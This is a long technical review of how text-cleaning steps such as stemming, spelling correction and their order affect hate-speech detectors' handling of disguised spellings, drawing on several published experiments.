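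Lemmatization normally leaves coded spellings unchanged too, since its dictionary has no entry for them. But like stemming, it merges singular and plural forms. Hemphill points out that reducing "Blacks" to "Black" changes more than the number. "Blacks" is a noun for people, while "Black" is usually an adjective, so the cleaned text no longer shows which form the writer used for the group.

This merging suits the rules' original purpose. *The Porter Stemming Algorithm* describes their main use as preparing text for information retrieval, which includes search engines. Someone who searches for "whites" may well want pages that contain "white", but a detector may need to distinguish the two words.

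### How much a merged plural can cost

Suppose that "whites" occurs in 100 messages, 60 of them extremist, and that "white" occurs in 900 other messages, 45 of them extremist. A message with "whites" then has a 60% chance of being extremist, compared with 5% for a message with "white". Stemming combines the two words into a single column that covers all 1,000 messages, of which 105, or 10.5%, are extremist.

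Before stemming, a detector that flagged every message containing "whites" would have caught 60 of the 105 extremist messages, a recall of 0.57, with a precision of 0.60. After stemming, a detector that uses only the stemmed word can flag either all 1,000 messages, with a precision of 0.105, or none.

Real detectors seldom depend on one word. A model that uses neighbouring words may recover part of the distinction between "white" and "whites", because people use the adjective and the noun in different positions. "White people are" and "whites are" still differ after stemming because only the first contains "people". The distinction is harder to recover with a model that only counts single words, although the count for "people" would provide weak evidence.

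### Why cleaning cannot add information

Information theory puts a limit on what cleaning can achieve. Let Y be the label, extremist or not, X the original text and g the cleaning function, so that g(X) is the cleaned text. The mutual information I(Y; X) measures how much knowing the text reduces uncertainty about the label. For any cleaning function,

I(Y; g(X)) ≤ I(Y; X)

Cleaned text cannot contain any information about the label that the original lacks, because anyone with the original can produce the cleaned version. This is the data-processing inequality. It is often impossible to recover the original from the cleaned text. For example, "white" in stemmed text might have been "white" or "whites".

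In the plural example, 10.5% of the 1,000 messages are extremist, so the uncertainty about whether a message is extremist is about 0.48 bits. Knowing whether the message contains "white" or "whites" lowers the average uncertainty by about 0.13 bits, more than a quarter, to about 0.35 bits. Stemming removes this information because it reduces both words to the same form.

The two sides of the inequality are equal when the function merges only texts that are equally likely to be extremist. For example, if messages containing "idiot" and messages containing "idiot!!" are equally likely to be abusive, and the exclamation marks add nothing in combination with other words, removing them loses no information that a detector could use.

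Expanding an acronym is no exception, even though the list of meanings brings in knowledge from outside the message. I(Y; X) describes the information that the text could give an ideal detector, one built with complete information about how every string relates to the label. Such a detector would not need "YWNRU" expanded. A real detector is trained on a limited number of labelled messages, which may not include the acronym, so the expansion can still help it a great deal.

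Cleaning helps only because of this gap between the ideal detector and the real one. Suppose half of the messages containing an insult are abusive, and writers spell the insult in 25 ways, each appearing in four training messages. An estimate of the abuse rate based on four messages has a standard error of 25 percentage points, which makes it nearly useless. Merging the spellings gives 100 messages and a standard error of five points. This improves the detector if the 25 spellings are about equally abusive. If one of them is a much stronger sign of abuse than the others, as "whites" was in the earlier example, the detector gets a precise estimate of the average across spellings, which is less useful than the rate for each one.

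The trade-off also depends on the detector. A detector with more training data benefits less from merging words, and a model that builds words from their parts can apply what it learns from one spelling to another without merging them. Mohammad found, for instance, that removing all non-letters reduced errors for only one of four models, a model that used fastText embeddings.

### The order of the steps

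Some losses happen only because two steps run in the wrong order. Chhabra and Vishwakarma give the example of "2nite". If the program looks the word up in a slang list first, it replaces it with "tonight". If it deletes digits first, it looks up "nite" and finds no match in a list that contains only "2nite". The same problem affects "$h1+", so any step that turns symbols and digits back into letters has to run before those characters are deleted.

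Lower-casing too early can also make hashtags harder to split. Chhabra and Vishwakarma split "#HappyHumpDay" into three words, which is easy while each word begins with a capital. Removing apostrophes before expanding contractions turns "he'll" into "hell", which affects harmless messages and could cause false positives. Rare words are better removed after the merging steps, so that stretched versions of an insult count together towards the cut-off.

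The pipeline that Poojitha and colleagues describe removes punctuation, then numbers, then word endings, before it corrects spelling. These steps reduce "$h1+" to "h", which leaves almost nothing from which to recover the original word. Removing word endings can also damage ordinary words. The pipeline uses the Porter stemmer, whose 1980 rules turn "communism" into "commun" before the spelling is corrected, and "commun" is one letter away from both "common" and "commune".

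However, the order that looks most sensible does not always work best. One of Mohammad's steps compares words with patterns for known swear words, in which an asterisk can stand for any character. The sequence that worked best for logistic regression deleted non-letters before this step, although the reverse order seems more natural. Many disguised words probably keep enough letters for the later matching steps to recognise them, though "$h1+" does not.

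Twelve cleaning steps can run in about 479 million orders, too many to test them all. Chhabra and Vishwakarma report results for eight orders on a combined collection of about 114,000 tweets. The accuracy of a support vector machine, a standard method for separating two classes, ranged from 92.3% to 94.8%. The accuracy of a decision tree, which classifies a message through a series of yes-or-no tests, ranged from 88.5% to 93.2%.

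These differences are large enough to matter, but the authors report only orders that performed well, so a poorly chosen order might do worse. Going by their numbering of the steps, all eight orders expand slang before deleting digits, so the comparison leaves out the mistake of deleting digits first, which turns "2nite" into "nite".

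## What experiments show about cleaning steps

Chhabra and Vishwakarma compared orders of the same 12 steps, so their results cannot show whether any of the steps was worth applying. That question needs a detector trained on uncleaned text as a baseline. Mohammad included one, training detectors on 35 versions of the same Wikipedia comments: the raw text, 19 versions with a single change and 15 with a sequence of changes. (The paper's own count of 20 steps includes the raw text.)

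Human raters had labelled the 159,571 comments under six headings, such as threats and insults. Mohammad merged these into a single "abusive" label, which covers 16,225 comments, or about 10%. A program that labelled every comment harmless would therefore be right 90% of the time, so F1 for the abusive comments is more informative than accuracy. Mohammad divided the comments into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this until every part had been the test set once (tenfold cross-validation).

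Besides logistic regression, Mohammad used three other detectors. NBSVM weights each word by how much more often it occurs in abusive comments, then fits a linear classifier. XGBoost adds up the outputs of hundreds of small decision trees. The fastText-BiLSTM is a neural network that reads a comment's fastText embeddings in both directions. The table gives F1 for the most relevant cleaning steps.

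| Version of the text | Logistic regression | NBSVM | fastText-BiLSTM | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.741 | 0.796 | 0.791 | 0.573 |
| Lower case | 0.735 | 0.794 | 0.806 | 0.576 |
| Acronyms expanded | 0.739 | 0.793 | 0.788 | 0.574 |
| Stop words removed | 0.730 | 0.786 | 0.790 | 0.564 |
| Rare words removed | 0.730 | 0.785 | 0.774 | 0.561 |
| Non-letters deleted | 0.734 | 0.791 | 0.804 | 0.570 |
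| Words with non-letters dropped | 0.658 | 0.708 | 0.721 | 0.482 |
| Stemmed | 0.732 | 0.778 | 0.802 | 0.592 |
| Lemmatized | 0.738 | 0.789 | 0.792 | 0.572 |
| Variants matched to a blacklist | 0.749 | 0.791 | 0.801 | 0.625 |

Dropping every word that contains a non-letter did by far the most damage, raising logistic regression's errors from 6,992 to 8,744. Mohammad suspects that the step threw away useful words such as masked swear words, which is plausible but probably not the whole explanation. If the program split the text at spaces, it would also have dropped "idiot!" and every other word with punctuation attached. The experiment doesn't separate these losses from the loss of coded spellings.

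Removing rare words also hurt all four detectors, and it hurt the fastText-BiLSTM the most. That makes sense, because fastText can learn more from a rare spelling than a word-count model can. But many of the rare words were names, so the result is only indirect evidence about disguised insults.

Stemming lowered F1 for NBSVM and raised it for the fastText-BiLSTM. Of the 34 cleaned versions of the text, 25 gave the fastText-BiLSTM a higher F1 than the raw text, but only three did so for NBSVM. With the best of those three, NBSVM made only 13 fewer errors across 159,571 comments. Differences this small may be chance, since even removing extra spaces changed the fastText-BiLSTM's error count by 11.

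Logistic regression improved with seven of the 34 versions, and all seven include a step that matches unusual spellings to known words. The simplest of the seven only matches words to a blacklist of swear words. XGBoost gained the most from this step, perhaps because each of its small trees can test only a few columns, so one column for all the spellings of an insult is much more useful than ten separate ones. NBSVM got slightly worse, perhaps because it was already using differences between the spellings.

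Mohammad advised spending little time on cleaning and concentrating on choosing a good model. The results support this for average performance, since NBSVM on raw text beat logistic regression on every cleaned version, the best of which scored 0.752. But Mohammad didn't tune the models and tried only 15 of the many possible sequences of cleaning steps.

### The same steps on tweets

Later authors have sometimes drawn a more favourable conclusion from this work. *Combating Toxic Language* (2025), a review for software engineers, cites Mohammad as direct evidence that certain cleaning steps improve toxicity detection. Some steps did help some models, but the review omits how often cleaning made detection worse. It cites Glazkova (2023) in the same way for hate and offensive speech, although those results were also mixed.

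Glazkova tested 26 techniques with six models on four collections of tweets. One collection distinguishes hateful tweets from merely offensive ones, so Glazkova used it twice, for five tests in total. The models were logistic regression, a random forest (many decision trees that vote), a linear support vector machine, a convolutional neural network, BERT and RoBERTa. The table shows, for four of the models, in how many of the five tests each technique raised F1.

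| Technique | Logistic regression | Linear support vector machine | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stemming | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Removing stop words | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Deleting digits | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Expanding acronyms | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Correcting spelling | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Shortening repeated letters | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Replacing swear words with a marker | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

Stemming and spelling correction usually helped the two word-count models but not BERT or RoBERTa. BERT and RoBERTa can already process a rare string in pieces, so they have less to gain from spelling correction. Spelling correction also lowered the scores of the random forest and the convolutional network in three of the five tests.

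Unlike the other repairs, shortening repeated letters helped the two transformers (the family of language models that includes BERT and RoBERTa) more than the word-count models. Glazkova attributes this to better tokenisation, as a normally spelled word is less likely to break into fragments.

Replacing every swear word with one marker can merge too much. On the hateful tweets, it lowered logistic regression's score from 93.0% to 90.5% and RoBERTa's from 93.5% to 90.8%. The marker replaced different words, some of them much stronger evidence of hate than others, whereas Mohammad's blacklist patterns merged different spellings of the same word. However, BERT improved in four tests, so the effect depends on the model.

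Most of the gains were small. Spelling correction never raised the score of logistic regression by more than 0.2 percentage points, while on most collections scores varied by about 0.5 to 1 point from one part of the data to another. On HatEval, a collection covering hate against women and immigrants, they varied by about nine points. Glazkova divided the tweets the same way for each version, so the difference between two versions is probably more reliable than these figures suggest. But Glazkova left significance testing to later work, so it is unclear which of the small gains are real.

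Glazkova also combined the techniques that had worked individually. The combinations often helped the older models, but BERT and RoBERTa did worse with them than with their baselines, lower-cased text for BERT and raw text for RoBERTa. A designer therefore cannot build a good pipeline just by combining steps that each helped on their own.

### Why the recommendations conflict

Some researchers recommend much heavier cleaning. Naseem and colleagues (2021) tested 12 techniques on three collections of abusive tweets and found that replacing slang and correcting spelling improved several detectors. The best sequence they found used all 12. It first removes web addresses, usernames and hashtag symbols, then replaces emoticons and slang with ordinary words, corrects the spelling, expands contractions and shortens stretched words. It then deletes punctuation, puts the text in lower case, splits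 hashtags, removes digits and stop words, and finally lemmatizes the remaining words.

Chhabra and Vishwakarma also found this order best in 2024. Of the eight orders they tested, it gave the highest accuracy with all five of their basic models, though sometimes by very little. The random forest reached 93.7% with it and 93.6% with the second-best order. For logistic regression, accuracy ranged from 89.7% to 92.9% across the eight orders.

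The results conflict partly because the studies tested different models. Naseem and colleagues used word counts for their older models and GloVe, a ready-made table of word embeddings, for their neural networks. Both benefit when a standard word replaces an out-of-vocabulary spelling. Neither they nor Chhabra and Vishwakarma tested transformers. Glazkova's results for word-count models partly agree with theirs, and the clearest disagreement is about models that only Glazkova tested.

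The two experiments also started from different text. Naseem and colleagues applied each step to raw tweets. For the word-count models and the convolutional network, Glazkova applied most techniques to tweets already stripped of capitals, inflections and special characters. If symbols are removed first, a spelling corrector receives "hte" instead of "h@te", so the two experiments tested spelling correction on different input.

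The effect of cleaning also depends on the collection of texts. In Glazkova's tests, spelling correction raised the scores of five of the six models on one collection of tweets and lowered the scores of five on another. Naseem and colleagues found that replacing slang helped most on the collection with the most slang. Mohammad guessed that cleaning helps more with tweets than with Wikipedia comments because the length limit on tweets encourages people to shorten words.

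Finally, a step that does harm on its own can be harmless late in a sequence. When Naseem and colleagues applied one technique at a time, removing punctuation was among the worst, yet their recommended sequence includes it. By that stage the program has already replaced emoticons and slang, so the remaining punctuation carries less information. Removing it may still do some damage, just less than before. Chhabra and Vishwakarma's results can't show whether it helps, because all eight of their orders include the step.

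The recommended order may not be ideal for coded spellings either. It corrects spelling before shortening stretched words, but a corrector that looks for words one or two edits away cannot recognise an insult with five extra vowels. It also lowercases hashtags before splitting them.

Siino, Tinnirello and La Cascia (2024), in *The Text Classification Pipeline*, also attribute the conflicting advice in this field to differences in data, techniques and models. They add that Naseem and colleagues examined only some of the possible combinations. The "best sequence" is therefore the best of those tried, with the detectors and tweets in that experiment.

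### Transformers and large language models

Cleaning is less necessary with newer models, but it still affects their results. In *Is text preprocessing still worth the time?*, Siino, Tinnirello and La Cascia (2024) applied three of the most widely used cleaning techniques, alone and in combination, to four collections of text from different fields. They tested nine models, including several transformers. On film reviews, the choice of cleaning changed the accuracy of XLNet, a transformer from the same generation as BERT, by as much as 25%. In some cases, a simple naive Bayes classifier with suitable cleaning beat the best transformer by 2%.

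The 25% is the gap between the best and worst cleaning methods, so it measures how much the choice of method matters, not how much cleaning improves on raw text. Film reviewers also have little reason to disguise their words. The result does show that a transformer's performance can depend on how the text is prepared.

The most direct recent evidence on hate speech comes from Abusaqer and colleagues, who combined three collections into 48,049 messages and trained the same models on raw and cleaned versions. Their cleaning turned numbers and emojis into words, then removed stop words and all characters except letters. RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 91.5% to 89.4%, or about 1,000 more errors. An LSTM, an older kind of neural network that reads words in sequence, fell from 86.2% to 82.8% when it used Word2Vec embeddings. A related network with GloVe embeddings hardly changed, and the best traditional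 model stayed at about 88.6%.

This comparison tests the whole pipeline at once, so it cannot show whether the lost stop words, the lost symbols or something else caused the drop. Abusaqer and colleagues also report that RoBERTa scored 91.9% on 267,388 raw messages and 90.7% on 451,709 cleaned ones. This is weaker evidence against cleaning, because the raw collection had equal numbers of hateful and harmless messages and the cleaned one did not.

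In an experiment unrelated to hate speech, *Exploring Efficient Learning of Small BERT Networks with LoRA and DoRA* (2025) removed stop words and punctuation, lemmatized the text and expanded contractions. It found no significant differences between cleaning pipelines and kept only the removal of extra spaces and special characters. Cleaning could still cause a serious loss on text whose meaning depends on a symbol, even if it makes no significant difference on ordinary text.

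Large language models can also do the cleaning. Braga, Milanese and Pasi (2025), in *Investigating Large Language Models' Linguistic Abilities for Text Preprocessing*, asked five small open models to remove stop words, lemmatize and stem. They then trained three word-count classifiers on the results and compared them with classifiers trained on conventionally cleaned text. On offensive tweets, the best average score was 76.7% with a language model and 75.9% with conventional tools. On hateful tweets, the figures were 51.3% and 49.7%, close to chance for two labels. The experiment had no raw-text baseline, so it does not show whether cleaning was useful.

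For coded spellings, what the models did to individual words matters more than the averages. When told to remove stop words from English text, the models also deleted between 13% and 30% of the words that weren't on the standard list. Some of these deletions were sensible, such as removing "user", a placeholder for a Twitter name, but Braga and colleagues did not count how many were disguised insults. The models also stemmed the same word differently in different messages, which recreates the problem stemming is meant to solve. Newer models may follow such instructions more reliably, but a designer would still need to check what they delete.

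Cleaning practice still varies in 2026. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a study of hate speech in Bangla, cleans text heavily for its fastText models. For models based on BanglaBERT, a BERT-like model for Bangla, it removes items such as web addresses and hashtags but does not stem words or remove stop words. This follows the pattern in the experiments, but it means a difference in scores between the two groups could come from the model or the cleaning.

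Other recent pipelines still use the older cleaning steps. *An Explainable DistilBERT-BiLSTM-Attention Framework for Binary and Multi-Class Hate Speech Detection* (2026) removes numbers and punctuation on the grounds that they rarely contribute to the meaning of hateful content, although its detector uses a smaller version of BERT. *Enhancing Hate Speech Detection on Social Media* (2026) includes its cleaning code, which deletes digits and removes usernames by deleting every "@" and the letters after it. That rule reduces "h@te" to "h", while deleting only the symbol would leave "hte".

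### What an average score can hide

All of these experiments are limited because they report how a cleaning step affects the average message, and most messages contain no coded spelling. A step can therefore raise the overall score by improving detection of ordinary hate speech, even if it ruins detection of hate speech that uses coded spellings.

Suppose a test set contains many harmless messages and 1,000 hateful ones, 40 of which contain a coded spelling. The table uses invented numbers to compare a detector trained on raw text with one trained on cleaned text.

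| | Raw text | Cleaned text |
|---|---|---|
| Plainly spelled hateful messages caught | 720 of 960 | 768 of 960 |
| Hateful messages with coded spellings caught | 30 of 40 | 6 of 40 |
| Harmless messages flagged | 250 | 250 |
| Precision | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| Recall | 0.750 | 0.774 |
| F1 | 0.750 | 0.765 |

Anyone who chose by F1 would clean the text, even though cleaning cuts recall for coded spellings from 75% to 15%. That choice might also look worse over time, because people who want to avoid the filter can learn that coded spellings usually get through. If 400 of the 1,000 hateful messages contained coded spellings and the detectors caught the same share of each kind as before, F1 would stay at 0.75 on raw text but drop to 0.60 on cleaned text, where the detector would catch 480 plain messages and 60 coded ones.

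The way researchers collect data makes this problem harder to see. Researchers built one of Glazkova's collections by searching for tweets with terms from a list of known hate words, and another mainly from tweets that an existing classifier had flagged. Both methods tend to miss hateful tweets that are disguised well enough to escape a word search or a classifier, and these are the tweets that would show what cleaning does to coded spellings.

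Glazkova's F1 is a weighted average of the scores for harmful and neutral tweets, which can make the effect look even smaller. In the test on hateful tweets, about a quarter of the messages are hateful, so a four-point drop in their F1 would lower the average by only one point if the score for neutral tweets did not change. The score for logistic regression varied by about that much from one part of the data to another. A small or absent change in these tables is therefore weak evidence about coded spellings unless the researchers also score the disguised messages separately.

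## When correcting a disguised word helps and when it does harm

Glazkova's averages show whether spelling correction helps a detector overall, but not how it affects a particular disguised word. A corrector may turn "stup*d" back into "stupid", which the detector can recognize, or turn an incitement to suicide into "keys". The outcome depends mostly on the corrector's word list, the length of the string and the surrounding words.

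### How a corrector chooses a word

When a string isn't in its word list, a simple spelling corrector finds the most similar words on the list and picks the one people use most often.

Similarity usually means edit distance, the smallest number of single-character changes that turn one string into another. Levenshtein distance counts adding, deleting or replacing a character as one change, and Damerau-Levenshtein distance also counts swapping two neighbouring characters as one. "Stup*d" is one replacement away from "stupid", and "idio.t" is one deletion away from "idiot". SymSpell, a fast corrector that Mansur, Omar and colleagues describe in *A normalization model for repeated letters in social media hate speech text*, returns the word at the smallest edit distance and prefers the more frequent word.

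For ordinary typos, this preference has a good justification. Given a string s, the corrector should choose the word c that maximises

P(c) × P(s | c)

where P(c) is how often people write c, and P(s | c) is how likely someone who means c is to type s. If the candidates are all one edit away and the corrector treats their errors as equally likely, only P(c) matters and the most common word wins.

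People who disguise words alter some words more often than others, and they have no reason to disguise "the". Suppose a pipeline has deleted the symbol from "h@te" and passes "hte" to the corrector. "Hte" is one insertion away from "hate" and one swap away from "the", which is far more common. The corrector therefore changes it to "the", which stop-word removal then deletes. If the corrector had received "h@te", "hate" would have been one edit away and "the" two edits away.

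When the intended word isn't on its word list, the corrector can only leave the string unchanged or replace it with a wrong word. A list built from news or encyclopedia text may well lack slurs or abbreviations used on only a few forums, and most of the words it contains are harmless.

Abbreviations are at particular risk because they are short. A three-letter string has 75 neighbours that differ from it in one letter, and only 17,576 three-letter strings exist. If the list contains 1,000 three-letter words, a random three-letter string has about four listed neighbours. A six-letter string has 150 neighbours, but there are about 309 million six-letter strings. Even with 10,000 six-letter words on the list, only about one random string in 200 would have a listed neighbour. Real words resemble each other more than random strings do, so the true numbers are higher, but the difference between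 short and long strings remains large.

### Letting the sentence decide

Gong and colleagues replaced the preference for common words with a test of how well each candidate fits the sentence. For comments and emails, their word list contains every word that occurs more than 100 times in a collection of English Wikipedia text. If a string isn't on the list, the program finds all listed words at the smallest Damerau-Levenshtein distance, so it ignores words two edits away if any word is one edit away.

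The program then compares the candidates with the surrounding words. It uses Word2Vec embeddings that Gong and colleagues trained on Wikipedia and adjusted with text of the kind they wanted to correct. For a candidate c with embedding v_c, and a window T_p of p words on either side, it calculates

dist(c, T_p) = min (1 / ‖v_c‖) × ‖Σ a_i v_i − v_c‖²

Here the v_i are the embeddings of the context words, and the program finds the numbers a_i that make the result as small as possible. The span of the context embeddings is the set of all vectors that can be made by scaling and adding them. The formula measures the distance from the candidate to the nearest point in that span, so a small result means a good fit.

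The program repeats this for windows of one to four words and adds up the results, weighting each by 1/p:

dist(c, T) = dist(c, T_1) + dist(c, T_2)/2 + dist(c, T_3)/3 + dist(c, T_4)/4

The candidate with the smallest total wins. Words next to the misspelling have the most influence, because they belong to all four windows.

In "the stupd and stubborn administrators", adapted from an example in the paper, the candidates for correcting "stupd" are "stupid" and "stud". The distances below are invented to show how the calculation works.

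| Window | Context words | Weight | "stupid" | "stud" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "the", "and" | 1 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| 2 | also "stubborn" | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 3 | also "administrators" | 1/3 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| 4 | no further words | 1/4 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Weighted total | | | 1.41 | 1.72 |

In the smallest window, "stud" is slightly ahead of "stupid", because the neighbouring words "the" and "and" can appear next to almost anything. A larger window includes "stubborn", which shifts the result towards "stupid". If the message were only "the stupd", the program would have almost no context to use.

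### Results on artificial misspellings

Gong and colleagues compared their method with three existing tools on text in which a program had altered either the most toxic word of each comment or the words most typical of spam. The table shows the share of altered words that each method restored correctly.

| Corrector | Toxic comments | Spam emails |
|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues' method | 0.840 | 0.786 |
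| Ekphrasis, a tool for social media text | 0.713 | 0.639 |
| PyEnchant, a general spell-checking library | 0.476 | 0.618 |
| A checker based on Google search | 0.323 | 0.526 |

Some of the errors show why context matters. Ekphrasis changed "ahte groups" to "ate groups" and the Google checker left it unchanged, while the new method restored "hate groups". PyEnchant changed "tobs", which stood for "jobs" in a spam email, to "bots".

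Correction also helped the programs that processed the text afterwards. The misspellings lowered a spam filter's accuracy from 98% to 72%. Correcting the emails before filtering them restored the accuracy, and the new method did this better than the other tools. On the toxic comments, it brought Perspective's scores close to their original level. A few comments scored higher than they had originally, because their writers had misspelled other insults that the method also corrected.

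The test favours the method in several ways. The altered words were at most two edits from the originals, and in the comments, Gong and colleagues altered only words that occurred at least 100 times in the collection, so the intended word was very likely to be on the list. They also adjusted the embeddings on the same collection of comments, so this training may have included some of the unaltered sentences. The method still got about one word in six wrong.

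### Results on real tweets

The more realistic test used tweets that people had labelled racist, sexist or neither. Of the 3,218 test tweets, 571 contained misspellings. Gong and colleagues added slang and other frequent words from the training tweets to the word list, so the program would not correct terms such as "lol". The detector, a neural network, had learned from uncorrected tweets, and the researchers corrected only the test tweets.

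| Corrector | Racism: precision | Racism: recall | Racism: F1 | Sexism: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.630 | 0.617 | 0.623 | 0.701 |
| Gong and colleagues' method | 0.640 | 0.681 | 0.660 | 0.692 |
| Ekphrasis | 0.630 | 0.617 | 0.623 | 0.701 |
| PyEnchant | 0.630 | 0.617 | 0.623 | 0.701 |
| Google-based checker | 0.569 | 0.702 | 0.628 | 0.700 |

The seemingly substantial gain for racism probably rests on very few tweets. Gong and colleagues don't report how many of the 571 tweets were racist. The smallest number that fits all the recall figures is 47, which would mean that the detector found 29 without correction and 32 with it. These counts are inferred from rounded rates, and 94 tweets would also fit, with a gain of six. If only three results changed, and correction were equally likely to help or hurt each one, all three would go the same way one time in four. The loss for sexism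 is even smaller, about one tweet out of roughly 130.

Judged on recall alone, the Google-based checker was the best of the four. On the same estimate of 47, it helped the detector find 33 racist tweets, one more than the new method did. But with the Google-based checker, the detector also wrongly labelled 25 tweets as racist, compared with 18 with the new method and 17 without correction.

Ekphrasis and PyEnchant scored the same here, although Ekphrasis restored far more of the altered words in the toxic comments. Accuracy on artificial misspellings was evidently a poor predictor of how much a corrector would help with real tweets.

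### How "kys" became "keys"

Gong and colleagues looked at why their method did not help with sexist tweets and found that these tweets often contained abbreviations. One tweet told people who watch women's fights in the UFC, a mixed martial arts league, to "kys", short for "kill yourself". The program changed "kys" to "keys", and the detector misclassified the corrected tweet.

Each step worked as designed. "Kys" wasn't on the list, so the program treated it as a misspelling. "Keys" is one insertion away, but the right answer, "kill yourself", is ten insertions away and isn't a single word, so it could never become a candidate. Better embeddings or different window weights would not have helped, because the context test only ranks the candidates it receives.

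Correcting the word to "keys" was also worse for the detector than leaving an unknown string. "Keys" is a familiar word that looks harmless, like the "itch" left over from "13itch", and nothing marks it as a guess.

In another tweet, about "nsw promo girls", the program changed "nsw", probably short for the Australian state of New South Wales, to "new". "New promo girls" is good English, so a test based on how well a word fits would tend to approve the mistake. Good fit is strong evidence only when the candidates include the intended word.

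These cases suggest that a disguised word can be corrected safely only if the intended word is on the list, the context clearly favours it over the other candidates, and the original string remains available. The original string matters because someone who sees only "keys" can't tell whether the writer typed "keys" or "kys".

A program has no access to the writer's intended word, so it can only use indirect signs to judge whether that word is on its list. A long string with a symbol in the middle and a single close candidate is probably safe to correct. A three-letter string with several close candidates is probably best left alone, unless it appears in a list of known abbreviations.

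Stretched words are among the easier cases, because all the original letters are still there. No single rule for cutting repeated letters works for both "dirrrty" and "sweeeeeeeet", so a corrector built by Mansur and colleagues chooses a rule according to where the repetition occurs. If one letter is repeated in the middle of a word, for example, the corrector first cuts the run to two letters and looks for a match using SymSpell, then tries one letter, and leaves the word unchanged if neither works. Its reported F1 scores are 9% and 13% higher than those of two earlier methods.

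Mansur and colleagues criticise earlier methods for not checking whether the replacement was the right word. The same problem affects a common measure of success, the share of unknown words that remain after correction. That share falls even when the replacement is wrong, as when "kys" is changed to "keys".

### What to do with a word the corrector can't identify

A corrector needs a rule for strings it can't identify with any confidence. *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019) tested three such rules with a neural network that reads the whole sentence and predicts each intended word. The program could pass an unidentified string on unchanged, replace it with a neutral word such as "a", or hand it to a second model with a larger vocabulary.

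They tested these rules on film reviews in which a program had misspelled nearly every word of four or more letters, apart from stop words. After correction, 6.9% of words were wrong with the second model as a backup, compared with 10.2% when the corrector passed unidentified strings on and 10.6% when it used the neutral word. Using the large-vocabulary model for everything gave 8.7%, so a bigger word list alone didn't give the best result. The larger model had to choose among many more words, and its training text was less similar to the reviews.

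Pruthi and colleagues also simulated an attacker who tries one-character changes until the classifier gets a review wrong. The attack reduced BERT's accuracy at classifying reviews as positive or negative from 90.3% to 45.8%, and their corrector brought it back to 75%. But the corrector that restored the most words didn't always give the best protection. An attacker needs only one version that works, so protection also depends on how many different outputs the attacker can get from the corrector.

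They call this property sensitivity. To calculate it, they divide the number of different outputs a corrector produces from a set of altered sentences by the number of sentences, then average the result over many such sets. Suppose an attacker tries 100 versions of an insult. One corrector restores 90 of them and turns the other ten into ten different words, which makes 11 outputs and a sensitivity of 0.11. Another restores only 80 but replaces the other 20 with "a", which makes two outputs and a sensitivity of 0.02. The second corrector makes twice as many mistakes but gives the attacker far fewer chances.

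Pruthi and colleagues chose "a" as the neutral word because it is about equally common in positive and negative reviews. In hate speech, a deliberately disguised string isn't neutral, and replacing it with "a" removes both the insult and the sign that the writer tried to hide it. They also trained the program only on changes inside a word, such as swapped or missing letters, so the results don't cover abbreviations.

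### Starting from known symbols or known insults

Some correctors don't use a general word list. *thaulab@EEUCA 2026* (2026), which describes a detector for toxic chat in games, uses a fixed table of eight substitutions, such as "3" to "e" and "@" to "a". The table turns "h@te sp33ch" into "hate speech" without searching for similar words. The system applies the table both when it gathers statistics about toxic words and when it scores new messages, so both steps treat these spellings the same way.

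A fixed table is predictable, but it can't handle exceptions. It would turn the number code "14" into "ia". "13itch" would become "ieitch", because the writer used the two digits "13" for the letter "b". "$h1+" would become "shi+", because the table has no entry for the plus sign. A spelling corrector would then have to choose between the swear word and harmless candidates such as "ship" and "shin".

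*Breaking the Cloak!* (Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2025) starts from a list of insults. It deals with Chinese, where people often replace an insult with characters that sound similar, such as those for "spicy chicken" to mean "rubbish". An ordinary spelling corrector would miss this, as it would miss 4chan's "skittles".

Their program compares every stretch of the text with a list of undisguised insults and marks each stretch that sounds the same or nearly the same. This finds most of the disguises but also many innocent words. The word for "clean", for instance, sounds similar to an insulting word for someone who argues about everything. A language model therefore checks each match by comparing the probability of the original sentence X with that of the sentence X′ containing the insult:

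log P(X) − log P(X′)

A negative result means the sentence is more probable with the insult. The program makes the replacement that raises the probability most, recalculates the rest and continues until no replacement makes the sentence more probable. Each correct replacement improves the context the model uses to score the others.

On one collection, matching by sound restored 78% of the disguised characters (its recall), but more than nine in ten of its changes were wrong (a precision of 9.7%). Adding the language model's check raised precision to 90.4% but lowered recall to 64.1%. On a second collection, matching alone had a precision of 85.8%, and the check raised it to 99.7% while lowering recall only from 89.1% to 87.7%.

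Correcting words against a general word list tends to turn disguised insults into harmless words. The context check matters even more when the list consists of insults, because correction then tends to replace harmless words with insults, putting abuse into messages that had none.

These results also come from favourable conditions. A program created the disguises by replacing words with similar-sounding ones, and Ma and colleagues based their lists on the same insults or search terms used to build the collections, so the intended word was almost always on the list. They acknowledge that their method restores disguised versions of known insults but doesn't discover new ones. It also doesn't cover emojis or characters split into parts.

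### Asking a language model to restore the text

A large language model doesn't need an explicit word list, and it may be able to interpret an abbreviation like "kys". *Genshin* (2024) uses such a model to restore text before it reaches a conventional classifier. The prompt states that an attacker may have added, deleted, swapped or replaced characters or words. The model should recover the original text, or return the input unchanged if there is no sign of tampering. It should also output the input alongside the recovered version, so a later program could compare the two.

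A model told to leave normal text alone may still change it. *Phonemizing User-Generated Text* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem for software that reads posts aloud, which has to recognize "ppl" as "people". The researchers had GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrite English posts in standard spelling before another program predicted the pronunciation. This reduced the share of wrong speech sounds from 29.8% to 18.6% for words in non-standard spelling, but raised it from 5.2% to 13.6% for words that were already standard.

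Most words in a typical post are standard, so small losses on them add up. With these figures, and assuming all words are equally long, rewriting would reduce total errors only if more than about 43% of the words were non-standard. MoNoise, an older tool built to rewrite social media text, did about as badly on standard words.

Jeon and colleagues avoided most of this damage by giving their model a standard form only as a hint, and only when the exact string was in a table of known pairs. Errors on non-standard words fell to 22.5%, and errors on standard words stayed low, at 4.7%. The table built from their training data covered 71% of the non-standard words in the English test set but only 25% in the Korean one. Such tables also go out of date, and the model still needs the rest of the sentence to determine whether "ig" means "I guess" or "Instagram".

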